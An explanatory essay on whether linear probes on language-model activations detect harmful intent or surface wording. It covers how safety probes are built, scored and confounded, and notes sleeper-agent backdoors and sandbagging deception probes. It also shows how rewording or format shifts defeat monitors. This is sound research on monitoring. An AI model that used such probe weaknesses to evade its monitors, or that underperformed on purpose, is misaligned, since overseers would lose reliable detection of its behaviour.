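# Do linear probes on language models detect intent or surface features?

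## What is a linear probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether those numbers predict some property of the input. The network itself stays fixed during this training. With a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true, or the intent behind a request, meaning what its writer is trying to achieve. AI companies now use probes to flag dangerous requests as they arrive, because a probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

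Probes often score close to perfectly on test data, but what they have detected is less clear. Harmful and harmless prompts in a dataset usually differ in vocabulary, length and format as well as in intent, and a probe can score well by using any of these surface features.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

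Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some technical detail, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step as:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text and adds a weighted sum of the information at those positions. In a model that writes from left to right, these weights cover only the token itself and earlier tokens. In the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?", the activations at "kill" therefore can't reflect that the target is a computer program. The activations at the question mark can, which is why many probes read only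 the last token.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, located such summaries by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a false statement placing Chicago in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced individual activations with those from the same statement about Toronto, which is true. Replacements at three places shifted the model's answer towards "true": the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer. They took their probe data from the full stop, and their results show that the choice of token can affect how much information about wording a probe receives. When they used the last word of the statement instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

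### Training a probe

To build a probe for harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects prompts and labels each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless). The researcher then runs the frozen model on all of them and stores the activations from one layer, either at a single token or averaged over all tokens. The researcher fits the classifier on part of the data, uses a second part to compare layers and settings, and reports the score on a third part that was not used for fitting or comparison.

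Linear probes differ in which tokens they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. These probes take activations from a middle layer of the model, and the basic linear probe averages over tokens. One harmful sentence in a long input barely changes that average. The team also built more complex probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses only the last token. On a model with 7 billion parameters, its linear probe has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation.

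The usual way to fit those weights is logistic regression. Write **x** for the activation, **w** for the weights and b for a constant. The probe's estimate that the prompt is harmful is

p = σ(**w** · **x** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the **w** and b that minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty summed over all examples:

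−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label

Confident mistakes cost the most. The problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A second method needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the harmful prompts, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

**d** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

The score of a new prompt is **d** · **x**. Researchers call **d** the difference-of-means direction.

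Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions, even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe the situation in general terms. As a simple example, suppose an activation has just two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first number for a true statement and subtracts 1 for a false one. Some other property, such as formality, adds f to both numbers, where f varies between statements. True statements then sit at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f). If formality is the same on average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves an activation. But if f varies a lot, this direction classifies badly, because the first number mixes truth with formality. Subtracting the second number from the first removes f, so logistic regression ends up near (1, −1) and makes no errors. It puts a large weight on the second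 number, even though that number is useless on its own for telling true from false.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, and the same Σ in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹**d**, which can differ from the direction of **d**. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same point geometrically, noting that the line perpendicular to the best boundary between two classes can differ from the line along which the classes are shifted.

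A probe's weights are a poor guide to how the model encodes something, and they can also be unstable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions fitted on separate halves of the same data. In one English setting, the two halves agreed at 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression, though this ranking may depend on the choice of layers and regularisation (the penalty that keeps weights small).

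Difference of means can pick up confounds, which are properties that vary along with the label. If the true statements in the example were also more formal, by 1 on average, **d** would be (3, 1), and the supposed truth direction would partly represent formality. Logistic regression can pick up confounds too, because it puts weight on whatever helps to predict the label.

### Accuracy, AUROC and thresholds

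A probe outputs a number, and a prompt counts as harmful if that number is above a chosen threshold. Accuracy is the share of prompts classified correctly, so it depends on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this dependence by measuring the chance that the probe scores a random positive example (here, a harmful prompt) above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

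Here are six prompts with invented scores from two probes:

| Prompt | Label | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine harmful-harmless pairs. Probe A scores prompts 1 and 2 above all three harmless prompts, which gives six correct pairs. It scores prompt 3 above prompts 5 and 6 but below prompt 4, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, probe A misses prompt 3 and wrongly flags prompt 4, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%.

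Probe B scores the positive example above the negative one in all nine pairs, so its AUROC is 1. Its accuracy is only 50% at a threshold of 0.5, because it flags nothing, but rises to 100% at a threshold of 0.25. Real probes can also score too low. The post *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that its probes consistently underestimated the stakes compared with labels from the language model GPT-4o. When a probe's accuracy falls on new data, checking the AUROC can show whether its scores still separate the two classes.

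AUROC can also drop below 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank the two classes in reverse order. Moving the threshold cannot fix this. Another post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, trained probes on role-played responses and tested them on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Across five small models, the AUROC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273. Something in the activations still separated the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the training data.

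For a monitor in live use, even a high AUROC can mislead, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service gets a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 real ones. Developers therefore set a tolerable false-positive rate and report the detection rate, which is the share of harmful prompts the probe catches, at that setting. With no false alarms allowed, Probe A needs a threshold above 0.70 and catches two of its three harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

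Scores also depend on the amount of training data. Wu and Wei measured the error (1 − AUROC) of a probe that reads every layer to classify statements as true or false. For each model, they estimated how many labels the probe needs to get halfway from chance to the lowest error achievable on that model. They estimated 240 labels for a model with 72 billion parameters and 8,200 for one with half a billion. A weak score from a few hundred examples may therefore reflect a shortage of labels, and Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that information is "not encoded".

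### From image classifiers to safety monitors

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the earliest probing studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" and the layer-by-layer method owe much to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition. It compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and keeps them from influencing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block measured.

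Alain and Bengio saw an apparent paradox in linear probes doing better on later layers, since those layers are computed from earlier ones and cannot contain more information about the image. They explained that the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, any information an activation contains about a prompt was already in the prompt's text, and a linear probe's score measures how accessible the model's processing has made it.

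For some years researchers mostly probed language models for grammar and word meaning, and later they applied probes to safety. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from a few generic exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. This direction identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. They attributed the result to triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

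Probes then moved from research into deployment. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that using a small first stage, such as a probe, to pass suspicious cases to a large classifier cut the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in the public version of Gemini, Google's main language model. In October 2026, Wu and Wei called safety probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

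### Four claims that a score may be taken to support

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a model's representations, often without defining the terms. For the question of intent, it helps to keep four claims apart:

- **The label is decodable.** A classifier can predict it from the activations.
- **The probe reads the named concept.** Its score follows harmful intent, for instance, and not some other property that happens to accompany it in the data.
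- **The model represents the concept.** Something in its activations tracks intent across different wordings.
- **The model uses the concept.** Its output depends on that representation.

A high score on held-out prompts shows that the label is decodable for prompts like those in the test, but it doesn't establish any of the other claims.

The high-stakes probe mentioned above could usually tell serious situations from trivial ones, but it was wrong to interpret its score as a measure of stakes. It also marked "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 is not necessarily identifying malicious content. Neither example is evidence of a flaw in the model itself, because a model may distinguish an emergency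 from an emergency exit even when a probe trained on its activations does not.

A probe can decode a property that the network has not learned to represent. For example, Alain and Bengio probed an image classifier for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 8% of the digits, while a probe after the random layers misclassified 2%. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its random layers happened to transform the pixels in a way that made the digits easier for a linear classifier to separate. In a language model, a probe may not need even random layers. If every harmful prompt in a dataset ended in a full stop and every harmless one in a question mark, a probe on the last token could score perfectly from the punctuation mark's input embedding, before the first layer.

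A model can represent a property without using it in its decision, so a probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. A probe might find an applicant's gender in the model's activations even if the score it gives the applicant doesn't depend on gender. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B with a difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression probe, both trained on the same statements about cities. The two probes classified a new set of statements about equally well, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations moved the model's verdict on false statements 77% of the way to its verdict on true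 ones, compared with only 13% for the logistic regression direction.

How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect a concept, so it doesn't need proof that the model uses that information. The filter still needs a probe that detects the right concept, because the people it is meant to catch can change their wording.

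## What would show that a probe detects intent rather than wording?

Intent is the writer's aim, and different wordings can express the same intent. Framing is the situation in which a prompt presents a task, such as a test or ordinary use. A surface feature is a property of the text that can change while the concept being probed stays the same, such as vocabulary, length, format or source dataset. What counts as a surface feature depends on the concept, so politeness is one for a probe of harmful intent but not for a probe of politeness.

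Belinkov notes that researchers must define a property before probing for it. Intent is hard to define by labelling texts, because a worried parent and a poisoner could both type "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" A model that sees only those words computes the same activations in both cases, so a probe can at most detect the intent that the text makes apparent.

A prompt conveys intent only through its words, so any probe for intent must depend on wording. A probe that detects surface features might give a higher score whenever the word "kill" appears, while a probe that detects intent would score what the whole sentence asks for. The two would agree on most prompts in a typical dataset, so researchers can tell which one they have built only by testing it on prompts where the two would disagree.

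### Two requirements

A probe for harmful intent should meet two requirements:

1. Its score stays about the same when the wording changes and the intent does not.
2. Its score changes when the intent changes and the vocabulary does not.

Four invented prompts show what this involves:

| | Violent wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | How do I kill my uncle? | Could you please help me put my uncle to sleep for good? |
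| **Harmless** | How do I kill a Python process? | Could you please help me put my laptop to sleep for an hour? |

A probe that detects intent should give similar scores within a row, where only the wording changes, and very different scores within a column, where the intent changes but most of the words stay the same. A probe that responds to the word "kill" fails both requirements because it flags the Python question and misses the polite request for help with a murder. Both requirements are necessary, since a probe that gives every prompt the same score meets the first and a probe that reacts to any change meets the second.

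Meeting both requirements on four prompts proves little. The harmful requests here mention a person and the harmless ones mention a computer, so a probe that only detects mentions of people would pass. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) warns of this shortcut, where a probe meant to detect moral content only separates sentences about people from sentences about circuits. The requirements have to hold across many different changes of wording and intent.

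*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains prompts that fit the second requirement, though it was designed to test when models refuse requests, not to test probes. It has 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as questions about killing time, killing weeds or stealing a car in a video game. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words.

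But a refusal doesn't show that the model failed to detect the difference. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to explain how to hurt anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the game, so the model refused even though information about the safe context had reached its output. Refusals are also a bad source of labels, because a researcher who labelled every refused prompt as harmful would be training the probe on the model's oversensitivity to words.

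### An example with two coordinates

A small calculation shows how a probe can fail both requirements even when intent is plainly there in the activations. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is intent, which is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. The second is sentence form, which is +3 for the "harmful" form (say, a blunt command) and −3 for the "benign" form (say, a polite question). In the training data the two always agree, so harmful prompts sit at (1, 3) and benign ones at (−1, −3). The difference-of-means direction is

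**d** = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6)

The probe then gives these scores:

| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, "harmful" form | (1, 3) | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| Benign intent, "benign" form | (−1, −3) | −2 − 18 = −20 |
| Benign intent, "harmful" form | (−1, 3) | −2 + 18 = 16 |
| Harmful intent, "benign" form | (1, −3) | 2 − 18 = −16 |

The AUROC is 1 on new prompts from the same source, which fall in the top two rows. It is 0 on a reversed set made of the bottom two rows, where every benign prompt scores 16 and every harmful one scores −16. Logistic regression has the same problem. If it starts from zero weights, each training step adds a multiple of (1, 3), so the weights end up pointing in the same direction. Nothing in the training data favours intent over form, and form moves the activation three times as far.

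All four activations still encode the intent, since a probe with weights (1, 0) would separate them perfectly. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent the concept. If the test set is large enough to rule out luck, such a score shows that the probe relies on a feature whose correlation with the label reversed between training and test. Reversing the sign of the probe would not fix this, because the reversed probe would fail on the original data.

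An overall score can hide this failure. If a test set contains all four kinds of prompt in equal numbers, the probe ranks three of every four harmful-benign pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. That makes it look like a mediocre detector of intent, but it is a good detector of form whose scores also depend slightly on intent. With form held fixed, harmful prompts score higher than benign ones (20 versus 16, and −16 versus −20). Researchers can see both effects if they report scores separately for each combination of intent and form.

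The probe can also fail when the correlation is imperfect. If form agrees with intent in a share q of each class, the difference of means becomes (2, 6(2q − 1)). At q = 0.9 this is (2, 4.8), and the AUROC on the reversed set is still 0. The AUROC rises above 0.5 only when q falls below 5/9, or about 56%. Logistic regression can do better if the training set has enough mismatched prompts, because relying on form increases its loss on them.

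Experiments also show that probes can be accurate while relying on features that are merely correlated with a concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on a representation that did not contain the target concept. Accuracy was about 50% when the concept's label was uncorrelated with a feature that the representation did contain, and it rose as the correlation grew. When the concept was present, accuracy rose with the correlation from about 94.5%, and the probe relied increasingly on the other feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that classifier probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but are not causally necessary for it.

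*Spawrious* (2023) tests how much an image classifier relies on background by using images that reverse the link between background and class found in the training data. A similar test set for harmful intent would consist of politely worded harmful requests and violently worded harmless ones.

### Breaking the correlation

**Matched pairs** are prompts that differ only in what decides the label, so length, grammar and topic cannot predict it. But if the prompts differ by one word, that word becomes a cue. Reblitz-Richardson found this with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier using only which words occurred, without a language model, got 86% right.

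**A crossed design** varies the concept and a surface feature independently, as in the table of four prompts above. With equal numbers in every cell, form no longer predicts intent, and the difference of means in the two-coordinate example becomes (2, 0), which lies entirely along the intent coordinate. Researchers studying evaluation awareness use the same design, crossing whether a prompt is a test with whether it is formatted like one. The design controls only for the features it crosses. For example, the four prompts cross intent with wording but not with the mention of a person.

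**Held-out words** check for memorised vocabulary. For example, the researcher removes every pair containing "betray", trains on the rest and tests on the removed pairs. **Held-out phrasings** go further by keeping a whole sentence pattern out of training. For **paraphrase transfer**, the researcher rewords the test prompts without changing their meaning and checks whether the probe's scores hold up. The paraphrases need checking too, because softening a harmful request may also change its apparent intent. In all these designs, both halves of a pair and all versions of a prompt have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can score well because the rest of the sentence was in its training data.

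Reblitz-Richardson tested held-out phrasings on OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. The 200 pairs in this dataset keep the main verb fixed and change a word or two that is mild by itself. They come in four patterns:

- The motive changes: "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes "to humiliate".
- The target changes: someone gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.
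- The consequence changes: keeping a secret leaves a sister "safe" or "hurt".
- The roles change: a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

A probe trained on three patterns and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8%, close to its 85.8% on patterns it had trained on. The words-only classifier scored 59.8% on the same test. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context.

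A probe on activations could still transfer by detecting unpleasant words in general, without representing the act described. Comparison with the words-only classifier doesn't rule this out, because that classifier treats every word as unrelated to every other, so what it learns about "humiliate" doesn't carry over to "hurt". The bread example counts against this explanation, because there the sentence labelled immoral contains the pleasanter word, "wealthy", and transfer reached at least 80% for every pattern. The result is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on memorised words, but it concerns the morality of described acts, not what the writer of a prompt wants. Reblitz-Richardson describes held-out words and paraphrase transfer as standard controls but ran neither, arguing that held-out patterns are stricter than held-out words and leaving paraphrases to future work.

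### Why training on all four cells is not enough

A probe that gets a near-perfect score in a crossed design may still have learned nothing about intent. In this design, the researcher trains the probe on all four combinations of intent and form and tests it on new prompts from the same four, so form cannot predict the label.

Suppose the four cells come from four datasets, and that each dataset leaves its own trace in the activations, in a number that is 1 for that dataset and 0 for the others:

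| Dataset | Activation |
|---|---|
| A: harmful, violent wording | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B: harmful, polite wording | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| C: harmless, violent wording | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| D: harmless, polite wording | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A probe with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gives every harmful prompt a score of 1 and every harmless prompt a score of −1, even though no number here represents intent. The probe has learned to put A and B on one side and C and D on the other. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) classify wording just as well, and (1, −1, −1, 1) produce a meaningless grouping of A with D and B with C.

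The result holds beyond this example. When an activation has three or more numbers, a linear probe's weights and constant give it at least four adjustable values. That is enough to give four cluster centres any chosen scores, unless the centres all lie in one plane. The probe's flat boundary can then divide the centres two against two in every possible way. Language model activations have thousands of numbers, so a researcher should expect a probe to be able to make any of these divisions, provided that each cluster is tight enough.

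A stronger test is to train the probe in one format and test it in the other. In the four-dataset example, training on A and C alone gives the direction (1, 0, −1, 0). Prompts from B and D all score 0, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the probe no longer appears to detect intent. In the two-coordinate example, training only on the "harmful" form gives the direction (2, 0). In the "benign" form, harmful prompts then score 2 and benign ones score −2, so the AUROC is 1. Ordinary testing on all four cells does not distinguish these two cases.

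Neuroscientists developed this test to study brains. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the result cross-condition generalisation performance, which is how well a linear classifier does on conditions absent from its training data. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that looked at pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses depended on a hidden context that switched without warning. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on all conditions identified the context with about 90% accuracy after a picture appeared, but accuracy on conditions left out of training was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the picture appeared, training on all conditions also gave about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on new conditions was about 80%, so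 similar probe scores came from quite different representations.

When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context fell in all three regions studied, but the ordinary score did not change significantly.

Bernardi and colleagues repeated the comparison in an artificial network, where they knew what the network had learned. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. From the last hidden layer, a classifier could decode almost perfectly all 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, including splits with no meaning. Only the two splits the network was trained to report generalised above chance to digits left out of the classifier's training.

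Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the method to Llama and Qwen language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The models had to respond "left" or "right" to made-up words such as "baf", under rules that reversed without notice. In some sessions, a model made one error after a switch and then answered correctly for words it hadn't yet seen under the new rules, which suggests that it had inferred the switch. In these sessions, the activations had the kind of geometry that supports generalisation across conditions. The experiment is about hidden rules in a game, but it shows that researchers can apply the test to language models separately from measuring ordinary decoding accuracy.

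### What a transfer test can miss

One successful transfer between two formats could be luck. A probe might be trained to separate cluster A (intent present) from cluster C (intent absent) in one format, then tested on the corresponding clusters B and D in another. If the four clusters are at random positions, the probe will rank B above D about half the time, and if they are also very tight, the AUROC can then be close to 1. Swapping the training and test formats adds less evidence than it seems to. With difference of means, each test comes out above chance exactly when the directions A − C and B − D have a positive dot product, so the two tests succeed or fail together. Bernardi and colleagues therefore average over all the ways of choosing training conditions and compare the result with what random positions would give. A test of an intent probe could do the same by using several formats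 and holding out each in turn.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a model may represent intent somewhat differently in different formats. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) studied how a word and its grammatical class mix in this way. It split a word's activation into a part for the word, a part for its class and a remainder specific to the combination. In all six language models tested, a classifier could recover the class from the remainder well above chance, with scores of up to 0.94 for part of speech. If intent and format mix similarly, the best direction for intent will shift between formats, even if the formats share much of it.

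An extreme case of mixing is the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post, reports that linear probes can decode even useless XORs, such as whether a statement is true XOR whether it mentions a banana. If the training data has only one format, a probe can't distinguish intent from "intent XOR format". Suppose intent contributes ±1 to one number in the activation and the XOR contributes ±s to another, with the signs agreeing in the training format. A difference-of-means probe then has the direction (2, 2s). In the other format the XOR changes sign, so a harmful prompt scores 2 − 2s². The probe still works if s is below 1, but if s is above 1 it ranks harmful prompts below benign ones, even though the first number still encodes intent.

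One commenter argued that features such as truth are usually more prominent in the activations than their XORs, which corresponds to a small s and would explain why probes generalise as often as they do. The post's author agreed that this was likely but found it hard to see how adding data could control for so many possible combinations. A developer can still make a monitor more reliable by training it on many formats, so that fewer of these combinations predict the label. Testing whether the monitor detects intent then requires other formats that were not used in training.

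## What do control tasks and selectivity establish?

Suppose a researcher has 120 labelled prompts and a model with 3,584 numbers in each activation. A linear probe can almost always classify all 120 correctly, whatever the labels are. To fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly, the probe has to satisfy one equation for each prompt:

**w** · **x**ᵢ + b = yᵢ

That makes 120 equations with 3,585 unknowns (the weights and the constant). They have a solution for every possible labelling, as long as no prompt's activation, with a 1 appended for the constant, is a weighted sum of the others. The researcher could label the prompts by flipping a coin and still find a probe with 100% accuracy on the training data.

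Testing on held-out prompts exposes this kind of memorisation. Coin flips for the training prompts contain no information about coin flips for new ones, so the probe's accuracy on new prompts would be about 50%. Held-out data gives less protection when the test set repeats items from training. A probe for grammatical class is tested on new sentences, but most of their words also occurred in training. It could learn a list ("dog" is a noun, "the" is an article) and score well without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. Researchers designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn such lists.

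### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They used ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word and then passes it through two layers that take in the rest of the sentence. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, or assigning each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The training data had 39,832 sentences.

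The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word and uses it for every occurrence of that word. If "run" gets the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective everywhere, whether the sentence uses it as a verb or a noun. The sentences, the activations and the set of 45 tags stay the same, and each tag is about as common as in the real data. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and having learned its tag in training. It can only guess the tags of words that didn't occur in training, which limits the highest possible score.

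Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared a linear probe with small neural networks (MLPs) that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
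| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the two neural network probes learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Their 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe on the real tags may therefore reflect their capacity rather than anything about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot, getting 71% of the random tags right.

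The networks and the linear probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the one-hidden-layer network often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that ELMo itself did not represent.

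Their second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. The control version randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. The one-hidden-layer network got 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the randomly assigned rules slightly better than the grammar.

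Control tasks can help researchers choose a probe. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. With 40% dropout, the bilinear probe's selectivity rose to 16.7, but the tagging networks became slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better for tagging. It raised the one-hidden-layer network's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, and the network was still 97.2% accurate on the real tags.

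Selectivity also reversed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first contextual layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer, being closer to the input, makes words easier to identify, and that the probe uses a word's identity to predict its tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy need not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

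Selectivity compares how well a probe learns real labels and control labels. It can't divide the accuracy on real labels into a memorised part and a grammatical part, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy come from grammar encoded in ELMo. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so the word alone is enough for most of the real task. In a later replication, a network trained on ELMo's input vectors, which contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, reached 93.7% accuracy.

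### From words to whole prompts

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. They are hard to apply to a probe of harmful intent because each prompt usually occurs only once. If every prompt gets its own random label, even a probe with unlimited memory scores about 50% on new prompts, so selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points and doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang explicitly distinguish their method from randomising each example. Their random labels have a structure that a probe can learn and reuse on test data. Barez and colleagues miss this distinction when they describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs.

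Randomising the label of each example is useful as a baseline, because it shows what score the whole procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. Suppose the researcher with 120 prompts keeps 24 for testing, tries a probe on each of 30 layers and reports the best score. With shuffled labels, each probe gets 12 of the 24 right on average. If the layers behaved independently, the best of the 30 would get about 17 right, or 71%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still make a useless probe look promising. To measure the effect, the researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and counts how often the score is at least as high as with the real labels. Some studies of evaluation awareness use random directions for a similar purpose.

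A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's method needs prompts that come in groups. If a dataset was generated from 40 templates, a researcher can give each template a random label and put prompts from every template in both the training and test data. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise a template and recall its label. If the probe also scores well on the real labels in the same split, the researcher should repeat the real-label test with whole templates held out of training.

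### Untrained models

A different baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the model with one that has random weights. This is useful because random layers can make inputs easier to classify, as they did with the handwritten digits in the earlier example.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word. They then trained classifiers to predict grammatical tags from the activations of these networks and of an untrained LSTM. With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech, and 8 points behind on a more detailed scheme with 1,327 tags.

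When Zhang and Bowman cut the classifier's training data to 1%, the untrained LSTM fell below every trained model and even below a simple lookup that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the detailed tags. Their explanation was that a classifier with enough data can recover the neighbouring words from the activations and memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word, and these did better with the untrained LSTM than with any trained model.

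If an intent probe scores well on an untrained model, that suggests the labels can be predicted without anything the model learned in training. A low score on the untrained model would not be enough to show that the probe detects intent, because training also teaches a model about topics, document types and writing styles. A probe that relies on any of these could do much better on the trained model too.

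The two baselines can disagree. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared three ways of reading parts of speech from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two were ordinary probes, one using logistic regression and the other a small network. In the third method, they placed a series of trained vectors before the input while keeping GPT-2 fixed, and read the tag from the model's own prediction of the next token. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. The accuracies, in percent, were:

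| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, reset model | Random tags, reset model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Small network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

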